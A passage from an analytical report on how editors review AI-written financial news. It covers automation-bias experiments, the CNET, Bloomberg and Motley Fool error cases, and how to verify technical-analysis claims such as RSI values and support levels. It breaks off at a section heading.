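Qazi et al. and Shaw and Nave planted wrong answers, so their results offer little evidence about omissions. In the student newsroom, four of the 26 faults traced to the AI concerned facts. In all four, the script had too few facts or left one missing or unclear, and the editor listed no false statement among them. Four cases are too few to support a conclusion, but they fit the pattern in the flight experiment.

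An AI draft also draws the reviewer's attention to the facts it includes, so an editor can check every sentence of the manufacturer's earnings story and still miss the cut forecast. A reporter writing from the company's release has to read it to find out what the story is. Similarly, the people without an aid in Skitka's experiment had to watch every instrument because nothing else would alert them.

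Repairing an omission also takes more work than approving the draft, because the editor has to read the source, decide that the missing fact matters and write a new sentence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material using suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and those who viewed AI more favorably also corrected fewer.

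### Checking when errors are rare

Qazi and colleagues put errors into half of the cases, and Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time. No publisher would keep a model with that error rate. If 2% of drafts contain a material error, an editor who reads 50 of them will find one faulty draft on average, and the other 49 will confirm the editor's assumption that the drafts are sound.

*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from Knowledge at Wharton, summarizes an argument by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School that careful review becomes more expensive as AI improves. In a simplified example with invented figures, a site can't see whether an editor has checked a draft, and can only withhold the fee for that draft if an error is found later. Checking takes effort that the editor values at $2. An editor who cares only about money will check if the chance of an error,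 multiplied by the fee, is more than $2. The fee therefore has to exceed $20 per draft when one draft in ten is faulty, and $200 when one in a hundred is.

Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational firm might limit its use of AI, accept occasional failures without human review, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. They argue from incentives and don't measure anyone's attention. Many editors would check to protect their reputation or out of professional pride, but these motives also weaken when editors almost never find an error.

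Reviewers can catch errors even when they are rare. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed tissue samples with and without an AI model's predictions. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations, or 2.3%. By the study's strict definition, adopting a wrong prediction harmed the pathologist's diagnosis in only 12 of those 120. The pathologists were examining the same tissue the model had classified, so they had the evidence in front of them, whereas an editor reviewing a draft has to look up the company's release separately.

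### Fluent prose and plausible sources

Language models write fluently, and people edit fluent text less. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit research-paper abstracts for submission to an imaginary conference. Some edited the published, human-written abstracts, and others edited versions written by GPT-4o. The researchers told only some participants whether a person or an AI had written the text. Participants could earn a bonus if reviewers accepted their edited abstract.

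The table gives the average size of the edits, in characters inserted, deleted or replaced.

| | Source not disclosed | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 310 | 248 |
| Written by AI | 245 | 211 |

When participants didn't know the source, they changed the AI text less than the human text. When told that an AI had written it, they edited it slightly less still, though that difference could be due to chance. People rated the AI abstracts as more readable, at 73 out of 100 compared with 68 for the human ones, and the more readable they found a text, the less they changed it. Participants with doctorates, however, made larger edits to the AI text than to the human text when they didn't know the source.

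Light editing may have been the right choice, because the researchers had checked the material GPT-4o wrote from and did not plant errors for participants to find. The number of characters changed also doesn't show whether an editor corrected a figure or chose a better adjective. Still, the result counts against the assumption in newsrooms that labeling a draft "AI-generated" will make the editor more careful.

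Cited sources can persuade readers just as prose can. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its cited sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

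In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician had first been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians who thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the cause may partly run the other way, since a physician who already believed the AI's answer may have read the sources generously. An editor can read a fully sourced draft just as generously, clicking the link, seeing the right company and quarter, and reading no further.

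*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) similarly warns that a fluent rationale in accounting can contain unsupported claims. It proposes verifying sources separately from any statement about how certain the AI is.

### Five rounds of editing and 26 bad quotations

Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth, in May 2026. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) says that the book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and that 26 of its quotations later failed to hold up. Five days after publication, a New York Times reporter asked him for the source of one, which the book attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Another was attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, who never said it.

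Rosenbaum had used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine language, and he believes it altered some quotations. His editors and proofreaders challenged citations. The false references he remembers finding were crude ones, such as dead links and quotations with no source. The review missed some false quotations that read well.

This is Rosenbaum's own account, and he has reason to stress how thorough the editing was. Even if it was as thorough as he says, it left about one bad quotation for every 150 changes. Editing the prose, however carefully, can't verify a quotation. The reporter found the problem by asking for a citation. For the new edition, Rosenbaum texted Swisher to confirm her words.

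### How many minutes each story gets

Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at the business magazine Fortune, often uploads a press release or an analyst's note to an AI tool, has it write an article, and edits the result. Roush (2026), in *This Fortune journalist is cranking out content using AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that he produced more stories in six months than any of his colleagues did in a year. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under a single byline at the business site Quartz on October 8, 2026, and estimated the byline's output at about 20,000 words a day. Roush also reported that the Decrypt Agent byline had 625 articles between March and October 20, which works out to about four per weekday.

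The next table shows how much time each item would get if one person handled everything in an eight-hour day. The Fortune row is for a day when Lichtenberg publishes seven stories.

| | Items per day | Minutes per item |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune (Lichtenberg) | 7 | 69 |
| Quartz (one byline) | 52 | 9 |
| Decrypt (Decrypt Agent) | about 4 | about 120 |

These minutes have to cover choosing the story, prompting the model, editing, checking, writing a headline and publishing. For Quartz they are clearly too few. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 83 minutes to read 20,000 words once, which leaves under eight minutes per article for everything else. If an average article there, at about 385 words, contains ten facts and each takes a minute to compare with its source, checking alone takes ten minutes, more than the nine available. Bishop and McDaid's professionals spent an average of 28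 minutes on one workbook and still left more than a quarter of its errors in place. Either other people share the work on the Quartz byline or many of the facts in its articles go unchecked.

The Fortune and Decrypt figures are compatible with real checking. An hour is enough to check a story against the one press release behind it, but probably not against several reports. Decrypt's two hours are hard to interpret unless we know how many editors are left and what else they have to edit.

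Lichtenberg says he does check. In *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties*, an interview with Simon and Adami, he called himself "the last set of eyes" on every word and described "hyper-speed checking back and forth" between documents to get the numbers and quotations right. He said he was already checking hundreds of statistics a day before AI. Even 200 in eight hours would allow less than two and a half minutes each. He admitted that his brain sometimes gets tired and that he has had "AI brain fry", a term for the fatigue of monitoring several AI outputs at once.

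Some financial news is published too fast for anyone to check it first. Lichtenberg used to work at Bloomberg, where staff raced to find the earnings per share in a company's release and could do it in about five seconds. Software cut that to about a millisecond, and the staff's new job was to "back-read the robot" and look for more information.

In experiments, time pressure has not made people trust AI more. Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 people in their second experiment 30 seconds per puzzle. On puzzles they did without AI, these people answered 32.6% correctly, compared with 46.9% for people with no time limit. But when they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 72.3% of the time, about as often as people with no limit (74.6%).

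*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports something similar for pathologists estimating the share of tumor cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, but their estimates were less accurate under pressure. Lack of time seems to cause harm by weakening the person's own answer, which would otherwise have exposed the AI's mistake. Editors form their own answer by reading the source, which is the first step they skip when busy.

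### Studies that found little bias, or too much distrust

The pathologists' 7% can make the bias look small because it is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right. The pathologists changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, and 38 of those changes were mistakes. The physicians in the skin study likewise gave up a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2%, but those 17 were 35% of the 48 decisions in which they were right and the AI was wrong.

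Chanda and colleagues argue that their physicians did not simply defer to the AI. The physicians adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had initially been wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had initially been right. Blind trust would have put the first figure near 100% and the second near zero.

These physicians, like the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had formed their own judgment before they saw the AI's. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot before thinking at all, and they deferred much more. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this difference to the order alone. Still, an editor who opens a finished draft has usually not worked out what the story should say, which makes the editor more like Shaw and Nave's participants.

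Physicians can also underuse good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians using conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a trial from the same year in which AI did improve physicians' diagnoses, but physicians working with it still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

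In finance, experienced auditors have shown the same reluctance. In an account published by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), researchers reported that these auditors discounted high-quality advice from specialists when AI had supported it. The researchers concluded that some of the resistance came from discomfort at the thought that digital expertise might outrank the auditors' own. To examine this, they had some auditors write about their strongest professional skills before receiving the advice (Gies Business, 2026).

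The auditors discounted AI advice that would have challenged the client's figures, and so accepted more aggressive estimates from the client's management. Their distrust of AI did not make them more skeptical in general. An editor who habitually dismisses warnings from an automated fact-checker could similarly end up believing the company's press release.

Managers whose companies were being audited reacted differently from auditors. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which managers decided how far to accept an auditor's valuation of a patent. At companies that use AI, managers accepted an amount nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a person, a difference of $1,045,391. Managers at companies that don't use AI trusted the AI almost as much as a person. Managers and auditors may have reacted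 differently because the AI threatened only the auditors' professional standing. Neither experiment involved approving AI-written text, so we can't use them to predict whether a given financial editor will be too trusting or too suspicious.

### Signs of rubber-stamp approval

Shaw and Nave list three measurable signs that people have stopped thinking for themselves: seldom overriding the AI, giving shorter justifications, and being too confident when wrong. *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, published by the trade site People Managing People, suggests checking override records to see whether the person named as accountable has ever overruled the system.

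An editor who never objects to a draft may not be checking carefully, or the drafts may rarely be wrong. If 2% of 500 drafts were faulty and the editor caught 60% of those, the editor would be expected to object about six times, and the chance of no objections would be about 1 in 400. If only 0.1% were faulty, the chance of no objections at the same catch rate would be about 74%. A publisher therefore has to know roughly how often its drafts are wrong before it can interpret a lack of objections. It can estimate this by having someone thoroughly check a random sample.

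Frequent objections don't prove that a reviewer is checking either, because a reviewer who checks should stop wrong drafts more often than right ones. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants overrode 20.2% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. If 10% of drafts were wrong, reviewers who stopped drafts at those rates would reduce the share of wrong drafts among those they approved to only 8.7%. At the rates for the group that received money and feedback, 42.3% and 7.8%, the share would fall to 6.5%. The participants were solving puzzles rather than reviewing market stories, so these figures only illustrate how little review achieves when reviewers are poor at telling wrong drafts from right ones.

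Logs can show when an editor approved a story too quickly to have checked it. Reading a 385-word story takes about a minute and a half, so an editor who approved one 20 seconds after opening it cannot have read it all. A long interval proves less, because the editor may have been doing something else. A record of whether the editor opened the company's release is more informative.

The edits are also evidence of whether an editor checked the facts. An editor who does will occasionally change a figure, a date or an attribution, or delete a claim that has no source. If an editor's changes over several months are all to wording, either the drafts had no factual errors or nobody checked them against sources. Anyone who only counted Rosenbaum's 4,000 tracked changes would have thought the review was careful.

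Written notes help if they are specific. "Revenue matches page 2 of the release; found no source for the reason given, so cut it" is hard to write without having looked. A reviewer can tick a box marked "sources checked" without checking anything, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* warns that mandatory verification can "become ceremonial". Editors' stated confidence is not much better evidence that they checked. Shaw and Nave's participants were right somewhat more often on the puzzles they felt surest about, but they were just as confident when the chatbot had given them a wrong answer as a right one.

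## What got past review in financial publishing

Outsiders can't see a publisher's approval logs, so they usually learn that a review failed when somebody complains about a published error. The best-documented cases in AI-written financial copy come from CNET, Bloomberg and the Motley Fool.

### CNET Money, 2022–23

In November 2022 the US technology news site CNET began publishing personal finance explainers drafted by an in-house AI tool. Readers saw the byline "CNET Money Staff" and had to hover over it to learn about the AI, according to The Desk's *CNET rolls back AI-created articles over errors*. After the site Futurism drew attention to the practice in January 2023, CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said that an editor "with topical expertise" had reviewed, fact-checked and edited every story before publication. Editors also wrote the outlines and expanded the drafts, according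 to Tobitt (2026) in *AI in journalism*, Press Gazette's running list of AI mishaps.

One of the stories that Guglielmo held up as an example explained compound interest. The story claimed that someone who deposits $10,000 at 3%, compounding annually, will "earn $10,300 at the end of the first year", as quoted in Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023).

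The standard formula for the balance is

A = P(1 + r/n)^(nt)

where P is the deposit, r the yearly interest rate, n the number of times a year the bank adds interest, and t the number of years. Here A = $10,000 × 1.03 = $10,300. The interest earned is A − P, or $300, so the story overstated the earnings about 34 times over. Its arithmetic was correct, but it called the balance "earnings". An editor who redid the calculation would have got $10,300 again and might have felt reassured. To catch the mistake, the editor had to ask what the number measured, or notice that a 3% account can't double a deposit in a year.

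The story also said that a borrower with a $25,000 car loan at 4% would pay "a flat $1,000 in interest per year". Lenders charge interest on the remaining balance, which falls with each payment. On a five-year loan with monthly payments, the borrower would pay about $916 in interest in the first year and about $2,625 in total, rather than $5,000. The story also claimed that a one-year certificate of deposit, a savings product that locks money up for a fixed term, compounds only once. Futurism found one at Chase that compounds daily and one at Capital One that compounds monthly. CNET's staff then found that the story confused APR and APY, two ways of quoting interest, only the second of which includes compounding. Gizmodo counted at least five inaccuracies, because a second example repeated the mistake in the first.

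CNET published the explainer in the middle of the controversy, when its editors had good reason to be careful. It stood for four days, from January 12 to 16, by the dates in InsideHook's *CNET's AI-Assisted Articles Are Making Big Mistakes*. Futurism noticed the errors, and Michael Dowling, a finance professor in Dublin, confirmed two of them.

CNET then audited all 77 of its AI-written stories and corrected 41 of them, or 53%. Some had been online since November. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reports that, according to Guglielmo, a "small number" needed substantial correction. Others had faults such as incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague wording. In some stories CNET replaced phrases that were "not entirely original". It said either the editor hadn't used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed the copying.

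The harm to readers from these errors is unknown. CNET had to publish a correction of more than 160 words on the one explainer, put a warning on almost every other AI story and pause the tool. The company said in its statement about the errors that "humans make mistakes, too", which Vice took as blaming the editor assigned to the story. When CNET later reworked the tool, it added better plagiarism checks and scores for quality and "AI likeness", according to MediaPost's *CNET Retools Its AI Content Process*. The likeness score was meant to keep the text sounding human. Neither that score nor a plagiarism check would have caught the incorrect $10,300 figure.

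The audit covered every story, whether or not anyone had complained, so it puts an upper limit on how well the original review worked. It found faults in 41 of the 77 stories. If all 77 drafts were faulty, editors fully corrected the other 36, or 47%. If only 50 were faulty, they fully corrected 9, or 18%. Editors therefore fully corrected at most about 47% of faulty drafts, assuming that the faults came from the AI and not from the editors, and the rate was lower still if the audit missed anything. But this rate counts a transposed number and a false account of how loans work as equal faults. CNET didn't say how many stories needed substantial correction, so we can't set a similar limit for serious errors.

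### Bloomberg's summaries, 2025

In January 2025 Bloomberg began putting three-bullet AI summaries above news stories on its Terminal, a data service that many traders and investors use. According to e-Forex's *Bloomberg launches AI-powered news summaries* (2025), Bloomberg said its subject matter experts would evaluate summaries "to continuously refine" the model. That might improve later summaries, but it doesn't commit anyone to reading a summary before it appears. A spokesperson later said that journalists had "full control over whether a summary appears", both before and after publication (The Washington Times, 2025), but they could have that control without reading the summary.

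These statements don make clear whether anyone read the summaries before publication or only after a complaint. The Wall Street Journal does tell readers that each of its AI summaries was "checked by an editor", according to *How the WSJ is using artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2025). Ragan's *Not every story needs bullet points* adds that a story editor decides whether to publish each one. In a January 2025 column on TechCentral, Bloomberg's editor-in-chief, John Micklethwait, wrote that summaries "save time for editors". They would save less if an editor had to compare each one with its article, though he may have meant the time it takes to write them.

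*Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025) cites a New York Times report that Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen AI summaries published that year by late March 2025. On March 26, Bloomberg broke the news of President Trump's tariffs on cars. The article gave the timing of the announcement correctly, but the summary above it was wrong about when a broader round of tariffs would come. A summary of a story about the sale of steel mills incorrectly said that the United Steelworkers union opposed the mill owner's plans. Bloomberg removed another tariff summary because it gave a date without attribution.

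The Washington Times found at least 20 removed summaries through a Google search. Neither count shows who spotted the errors, how long they stayed up, or what they cost. Micklethwait wrote that Bloomberg's readers "will trade millions of dollars" based on its stories, and a wrong tariff date could plausibly lead to a bad trade, but the reports mention no such loss.

Bloomberg responded that 99% of its summaries met its editorial standards. If the 36 corrections the Times counted were the other 1%, Bloomberg would have published 3,600 summaries, or about 48 a day over 75 days. The actual number could be near that or many times higher, since Bloomberg publishes about 5,000 stories a day and Micklethwait wrote that it was testing summaries on "some longer stories". If Bloomberg published 500 summaries a day, the total would be 37,500. Even if 99% met its standards, 375 would not, and about nine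 in ten of those would have stayed up uncorrected.

The 99% also measures the summaries rather than the review, since it would be the same if the model got 99% right by itself and nobody read them. These errors were among the easiest in financial publishing to find, because the correct date and the union's position were in the article directly below each summary.

### The Motley Fool and Roadzen, August 2025

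The Motley Fool, a US publisher of investment advice, runs AI-written earnings reports under the byline "JesterAI". On an undated version of JesterAI's author page, the company promises that "every article is fact checked by a human before it is published". Quartz's *This insurance company's stock tumbled after an AI-generated article reported inaccurate data* described the page in August 2025. It quoted the company's acceptance of "ultimate responsibility" for JesterAI's content but not the sentence about fact-checking, so it is unclear whether the promise was on the page at the time.

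On August 13, 2025, Roadzen, a small Nasdaq-listed company that sells technology for car insurance, reported quarterly revenue of $10.9 million. The Motley Fool published a JesterAI article on the results the next day. A syndicated copy on the German site finanzen.net, *Roadzen Posts 22% Q1 Revenue Gain*, gives analysts' revenue estimate as $21.26 million, which made it look as if Roadzen had missed by 48.7%. The real estimate was $11.4 million, so the miss was less than 5%. The article also listed an expected profit of one cent a share. Roadzen had lost five cents a share, which the company described as in line with expectations.

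The article gave Roadzen's revenue correctly, and an editor who checked it against the company's release would have found no error. Company releases often leave out analysts' forecasts, so an editor has to check those elsewhere. The $21.26 million forecast may have come from a faulty data feed, or the model may have invented it.

Still, the article gave an editor reason to be suspicious. It reported that revenue had risen 22% to $10.9 million, which puts the previous year's figure at about $8.9 million. If analysts had expected $21.26 million, they would have been predicting growth of about 138%. An editor who worked that out would have wanted to see the forecast.

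It is unclear whether anyone reviewed the article before publication. If someone did, they missed a number almost twice what it should have been; otherwise, the article is not evidence of how well the Fool's reviewers catch errors. Other publishers have admitted that a promised check didn't happen. According to Tobitt, the Danish newspaper Politiken said in 2025 that its procedures always required human approval, but that staff had not properly checked an AI-written fact box full of errors. The publisher of Forbes in Belgium labeled AI articles as reviewed and edited by its editorial team, although one of its executives had told the broadcaster VRT News that the articles "have not been editorially reviewed". These examples are a reason not to treat a notice on an author page as evidence that someone checked a particular story.

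The Fool corrected its article on August 15, one day after publishing it. Roadzen publicized the error in an August 18 press release, which is reproduced in Quiver Quantitative's *Roadzen clarifies Q1 2026 results following inaccurate media reports*. The release doesn't identify who alerted the Fool. Nasdaq had removed the article from its website by August 18. The finanzen.net copy still had the wrong estimate in October 2025, and in May 2026 a machine-written digest from AllMind AI still reported a "severe top-line miss" of 48.7%.

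Quiver Quantitative put an AI summary above Roadzen's corrective release, with a warning that the model may make mistakes. Roadzen had written that the improvement in one of its profit measures was "a full quarter ahead of analyst expectations", meaning three months early. The summary changed this to "exceeding analyst expectations by a full quarter", which an investor could easily read as beating them by 25%.

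Roadzen's shares fell 10.2% on August 14. That was also the first full trading day after the results, and investors had real reasons to sell, since revenue was slightly below forecasts and the company was still losing money. On August 18, after Roadzen's release, the shares were up 11.5% by the afternoon. The two moves nearly cancel out, but this is weak evidence that the article caused the fall, because a day of trading came between them and the release also included record revenue and two analysts' "Buy" ratings. Prices from the minutes before and after the article appeared would be much better evidence of its effect. Without them, it is reasonable to think that the article contributed to the fall, but not that it caused all of it.

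### Cases from 2026

The two financial press episodes that Tobitt lists for August 2026 concern undisclosed use of AI rather than wrong figures. The Financial Times published an opinion article on US tariffs by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann, and later disclosed in a note that AI had been used to condense a longer draft before he submitted the article. The paper's code of conduct bans AI from the writing process, but its editors worked on the article and did not stop it from being published. The Wall Street Journal defended a column on US Treasury policy by the hedge fund billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller, who said he uses AI to write everything. Its opinion editor argued that the column was Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion".

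Both cases show that an editor can work closely on a financial article without knowing how its author produced it. An editor who doesn't know that a model condensed the text has no special reason to check whether the meaning changed. Neither case provides much evidence about how well editors catch factual errors.

In a general news story in April 2026, The New York Times presented an AI tool's summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. The paper took more than two weeks to correct the error, and said in a note that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. A market story could misquote a chief executive or central banker in the same way, and the made-up remark might sound just like something that person would say.

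Financial news services also issue corrections that have no known connection with AI. On October 15, 2026, Dow Jones reported on a fall in European technology shares without specifying whether STMicroelectronics had risen or fallen 6.45%. The correction came 23 minutes later, according to the times in Morningstar's *Correction to European AI Stocks Article* (2026). The notice doesn't identify who or what wrote the original. If an AI tool had written it, the omission might well have been listed as an AI failure.

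### What finance staff believe got through

Errors in client documents seldom become public, because neither the firm nor the client has much reason to publicize them. The Macabacus survey is one of the few sources on them, and 62% of its respondents believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker.

Randall reports that the other 38% were confident that no such error had occurred. The two groups add up to 100%, with no separate group for people who didn't know, so some of the 62% may have been unsure. If the 46% who answered "probably, but no one noticed" are a share of the 62%, as Randall's wording suggests, about a third of all respondents had something more definite in mind. If Macabacus meant 46% of all respondents, only about 16% did.

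The question also combined errors that reached clients with errors that reached internal decision-makers. An error that reaches a client has got past review, but one that reaches an internal decision-maker may only have reached the next reviewer, who can still stop it. Randall gives 75,000 as the number of users surveyed but doesn't say how many answered, and people who had seen an AI error may have been more likely to reply.

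Even if every respondent's belief was correct, the survey counted people, not documents. Suppose each respondent handles 200 AI-assisted documents a year, and each document has a 1 in 200 chance of going out with an error. The chance that a respondent lets through at least one error that year is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. The survey's most striking number could therefore come from a process that gets 99.5% of documents right. It could also come from a much worse one, because a respondent who let through 50 errors would count only once.

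Thirty-six percent of daily or weekly AI users said their firms had no guardrails. When asked what would give them more confidence in AI-generated content, 27% chose a full record of what the AI had changed, 27% chose mandatory human review when one person hands work to another, and 25% chose automated verification inside the tools they already use. Macabacus sells that last kind of product, but it was no more popular than human review. Only 5% thought firm-approved tools alone would be enough.

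### The kinds of error that escaped

The table sorts the errors from the CNET, Bloomberg and Roadzen cases by the check that would have caught them.

| Kind of error | Examples | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Right number, wrong meaning | A $10,300 balance described as earnings | Asking what the number measures |
| False general statement | Flat yearly interest on car loans; certificates that compound only once | Knowing the subject, or finding one counterexample |
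| Mismatch with the source | Wrong tariff date; wrong position for the steelworkers' union | Comparing the summary with the article |
| Wrong figure from outside the main source | Revenue estimate of $21.26 million | Looking up analysts' forecasts |
| Copied or unattributed material | CNET's borrowed phrases; Bloomberg's unattributed tariff date | Running a plagiarism checker; asking who gave the date |
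| Clerical slip | Transposed numbers; incomplete company names | Comparing each detail with its source |

An editor could have made most of these checks in a few minutes, but no single check would have caught everything. Comparing a text with its source works well for Bloomberg's summaries, but CNET's explainers had no single source document to compare with. Knowing the subject would have helped most at CNET, where editors supposedly had that knowledge. Recalculating would have helped with Roadzen if the editor had thought to work out the growth rate, but it would not have helped with the $10,300 figure.

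The publishers didn't report how many errors of each kind they found, so the table can't show which kinds are most common. The number of errors also doesn't show how much harm they could do. A single wrong estimate may have moved Roadzen's share price, while dozens of incomplete company names would probably have harmed nobody.

None of the errors in the table is an omitted forecast cut or an invented reason for a price move. Editors may catch those, but more likely nobody complains about them. Roadzen could easily prove that the $21.26 million figure was wrong, and had a strong reason to. A company has no reason to ask for a correction when a model leaves out its bad news, and readers don't know what is missing.

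### Comparing with human-written copy

Like a count of corrections, a list of incidents omits the errors that editors caught, which makes review look worse than it is, and the errors that nobody noticed, which makes it look better. The list alone doesn't show which effect is larger. If CNET's editors had removed 500 mistakes before publishing the 77 explainers, the public record would look the same unless CNET had counted them, as some Norwegian newsrooms have done with their own fixes.

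Critics also look harder at AI-written copy. Futurism examined CNET's explainer because a model had written it, and The New York Times counted Bloomberg's corrections for a report on AI. The 77 explainers made up about 1% of what CNET published in that period. The audit CNET announced covered only the AI stories, not the roughly 7,600 others.

Scott Maier's newspaper survey gives a rough correction rate for human work. The papers had corrected 23 flawed stories, just under 1% of the roughly 2,480 that the replies covered. CNET's rate was similar, at 1 story in 77 (1.3%), if we count only the explainer that Futurism complained about. The audit raised that rate to 53% by finding errors that had been in the stories all along.

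Maier's respondents reported errors in about half of the human-written stories, which is close to the 53% from CNET's audit. The match is partly a coincidence, because Maier counted what the people in news stories considered wrong, while CNET counted vague wording and copied phrases in basic explainers, which should be easier to get right than news. Still, given Maier's figure, CNET's 53% isn't enough to conclude that AI drafts with human review are less accurate than human drafts. To test that, auditors would have to apply the same criteria to AI-written and human-written explainers from the same desk, without knowing which were which.

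## Fabricated technical signals

A formula, a source document or a bank's actual terms could disprove the errors that came to light at CNET, Bloomberg and the Motley Fool. Technical signals, the statements about future prices in many AI-written price reports, can be harder to disprove. An editor can recompute some exactly, but others are correct under one definition and wrong under another, and some would fit almost anything the market did.

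### Signals an editor can recompute

A simple moving average is the sum of the last n closing prices divided by n. It smooths out daily fluctuations, and traders often treat a price crossing its moving average as a signal. An exponential moving average gives more weight to recent prices. *Reasoning on Time-Series for Financial Technical Analysis* (2025) defines today's exponential average as α times today's price plus (1 − α) times yesterday's average, where α is a fraction between 0 and 1. Volume claims take even less arithmetic to check. If a report puts volume at 137% above average, the editor can check that the day's volume divided by the average is 2.37, provided the report makes clear which days the average covers.

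The relative strength index, or RSI, is a common basis for calling a price "overbought". Ntale (2026), in *AI Trading*, credits it to J. Welles Wilder, who developed it in 1978. It compares the average gain G with the average loss L over a number of periods, usually 14:

RSI = 100 − 100/(1 + G/L)

The index lies between 0 and 100. Traders conventionally call a price overbought when the index is above 70 and oversold when it is below 30. The formula simplifies to 100 × G/(G + L), so the index is the percentage of the price's total movement, up and down, that was upward.

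Suppose the average gain G is 0.8 and the average loss L is 0.5. Then G/L is 1.6, and the RSI is 100 − 100/2.6, or 61.5. A draft that reports 74 and calls the price overbought has both the number and the label wrong. With the same average loss, an RSI of 74 would require an average gain of about 1.42.

An editor couldn't spot the error from the text alone, because 74 is an ordinary value for a price that has been rising. To catch it, the editor needs 15 consecutive closing prices, which give 14 changes, and has to know whether a period is an hour or a day. For a crypto token, the editor also needs to know which exchange the prices came from, since prices differ slightly between exchanges. A feed that supplies only the current price and its change over 24 hours isn't enough.

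The editor must also average the changes in the same way as the publisher's software. *Toward Expert Investment Teams* (2026) uses exponentially smoothed averages, which can give a very different answer from simple ones. Suppose a price falls by 1 in each of seven periods and then rises by 1.6 in each of the next seven. The simple average gain is 0.8 and the simple average loss is 0.5, so the RSI is again 61.5. With exponential smoothing that weights each period 13/15 as much as the one after it, a common choice for 14 periods, the RSI is about 81. An editor who recomputed the index with simple averages might wrongly change a correct figure.

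The cutoff for "overbought" is a choice too. *Backtrader-Bench* (2026), a test of AI trading agents, includes a strategy that buys when the RSI drops below 10 and sells when it rises above 90, so by that standard even an RSI of 81 isn't overbought.

### Support, resistance and chart patterns

Resistance, the counterpart of support, is a price that supposedly acts as a ceiling instead of a floor. Reuters' *Mapping the Market* (2026), a daily column by the agency's journalists, lists several common ways to find support: earlier highs and lows, moving averages, big round numbers, and Fibonacci retracements, which are levels a set percentage of the way back through an earlier price move. These methods can give different levels for the same price history, and none of them is the correct one.

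An editor can still check a level if the writer gives its basis. On November 4, 2026, the Reuters column listed three supports for bitcoin: $75,001, the midpoint of the rise from mid-August to late September; $73,188, the 200-day moving average; and a set of mid-August lows just above $62,000. The column also gave bitcoin's September high, $87,315.30. An editor could calculate without opening a chart that, if $75,001 is the midpoint, the rise must have begun at 2 × 75,001 − 87,315.30, or $62,686.70, which agrees with the mid-August lows.

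MNI's *WTI TECHS*, a list of levels for US crude oil futures, is even easier to check because it gives a reason for every number. Its support at $58.53 is the low of January 20, and its resistance at $68.00 is a round number. Anyone with a price history could check the list line by line.

Many headlines name a price level without explaining why it matters. The level in "Critical $3.00 Support Crumbles", from a story about Toncoin on CoinDesk's *Technical Analysis* page, could be a round number, an earlier low or both. An editor who tries one definition after another will probably find one that gives a number close to the model's, so this check would pass nearly anything. A publisher can prevent that by deciding in advance which definitions it accepts. It can then treat a level that fits none of them as fabricated.

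Chart patterns also need precise definitions. A "breakout" occurs when a price leaves the range it has been trading in, but someone has to specify how long the range must have lasted, whether the price must close outside it or only move outside it briefly, and how much volume must come with the move. Without those rules, two careful editors could look at the same chart and disagree about whether the draft is right to call it a breakout.

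### Claims that no available data could contradict

"Institutional accumulation" means that large professional investors are buying. Ordinary price and volume data can't show this, because they don't identify the traders and every purchase is also a sale. Heavy volume is as consistent with institutions selling to the public as with institutions buying from it. An exchange might be able to tell from its account records, but an editor can't see those.

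CoinDesk's *CD Analytics* is the author page for the crypto news site's AI tool. A copy of the page on another website includes a summary of a story about a 4% fall in XRP, with the explanation that institutional accumulation "absorbs selling pressure". Institutional accumulation would have explained a 4% rise equally well.

Other summaries attach a claim about what traders were thinking to a number that an editor can check. CoinDesk reported that dogecoin's trading volume had reached 721 million tokens, "indicating active repositioning rather than thin price movement". In another story, XRP's volatility of about 2.7% was "reflecting indecision rather than capitulation". An editor who confirms the 721 million or the 2.7% may well feel that the whole sentence is sound, even though the data don't show what traders were thinking.

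### CoinDesk's AI price reports

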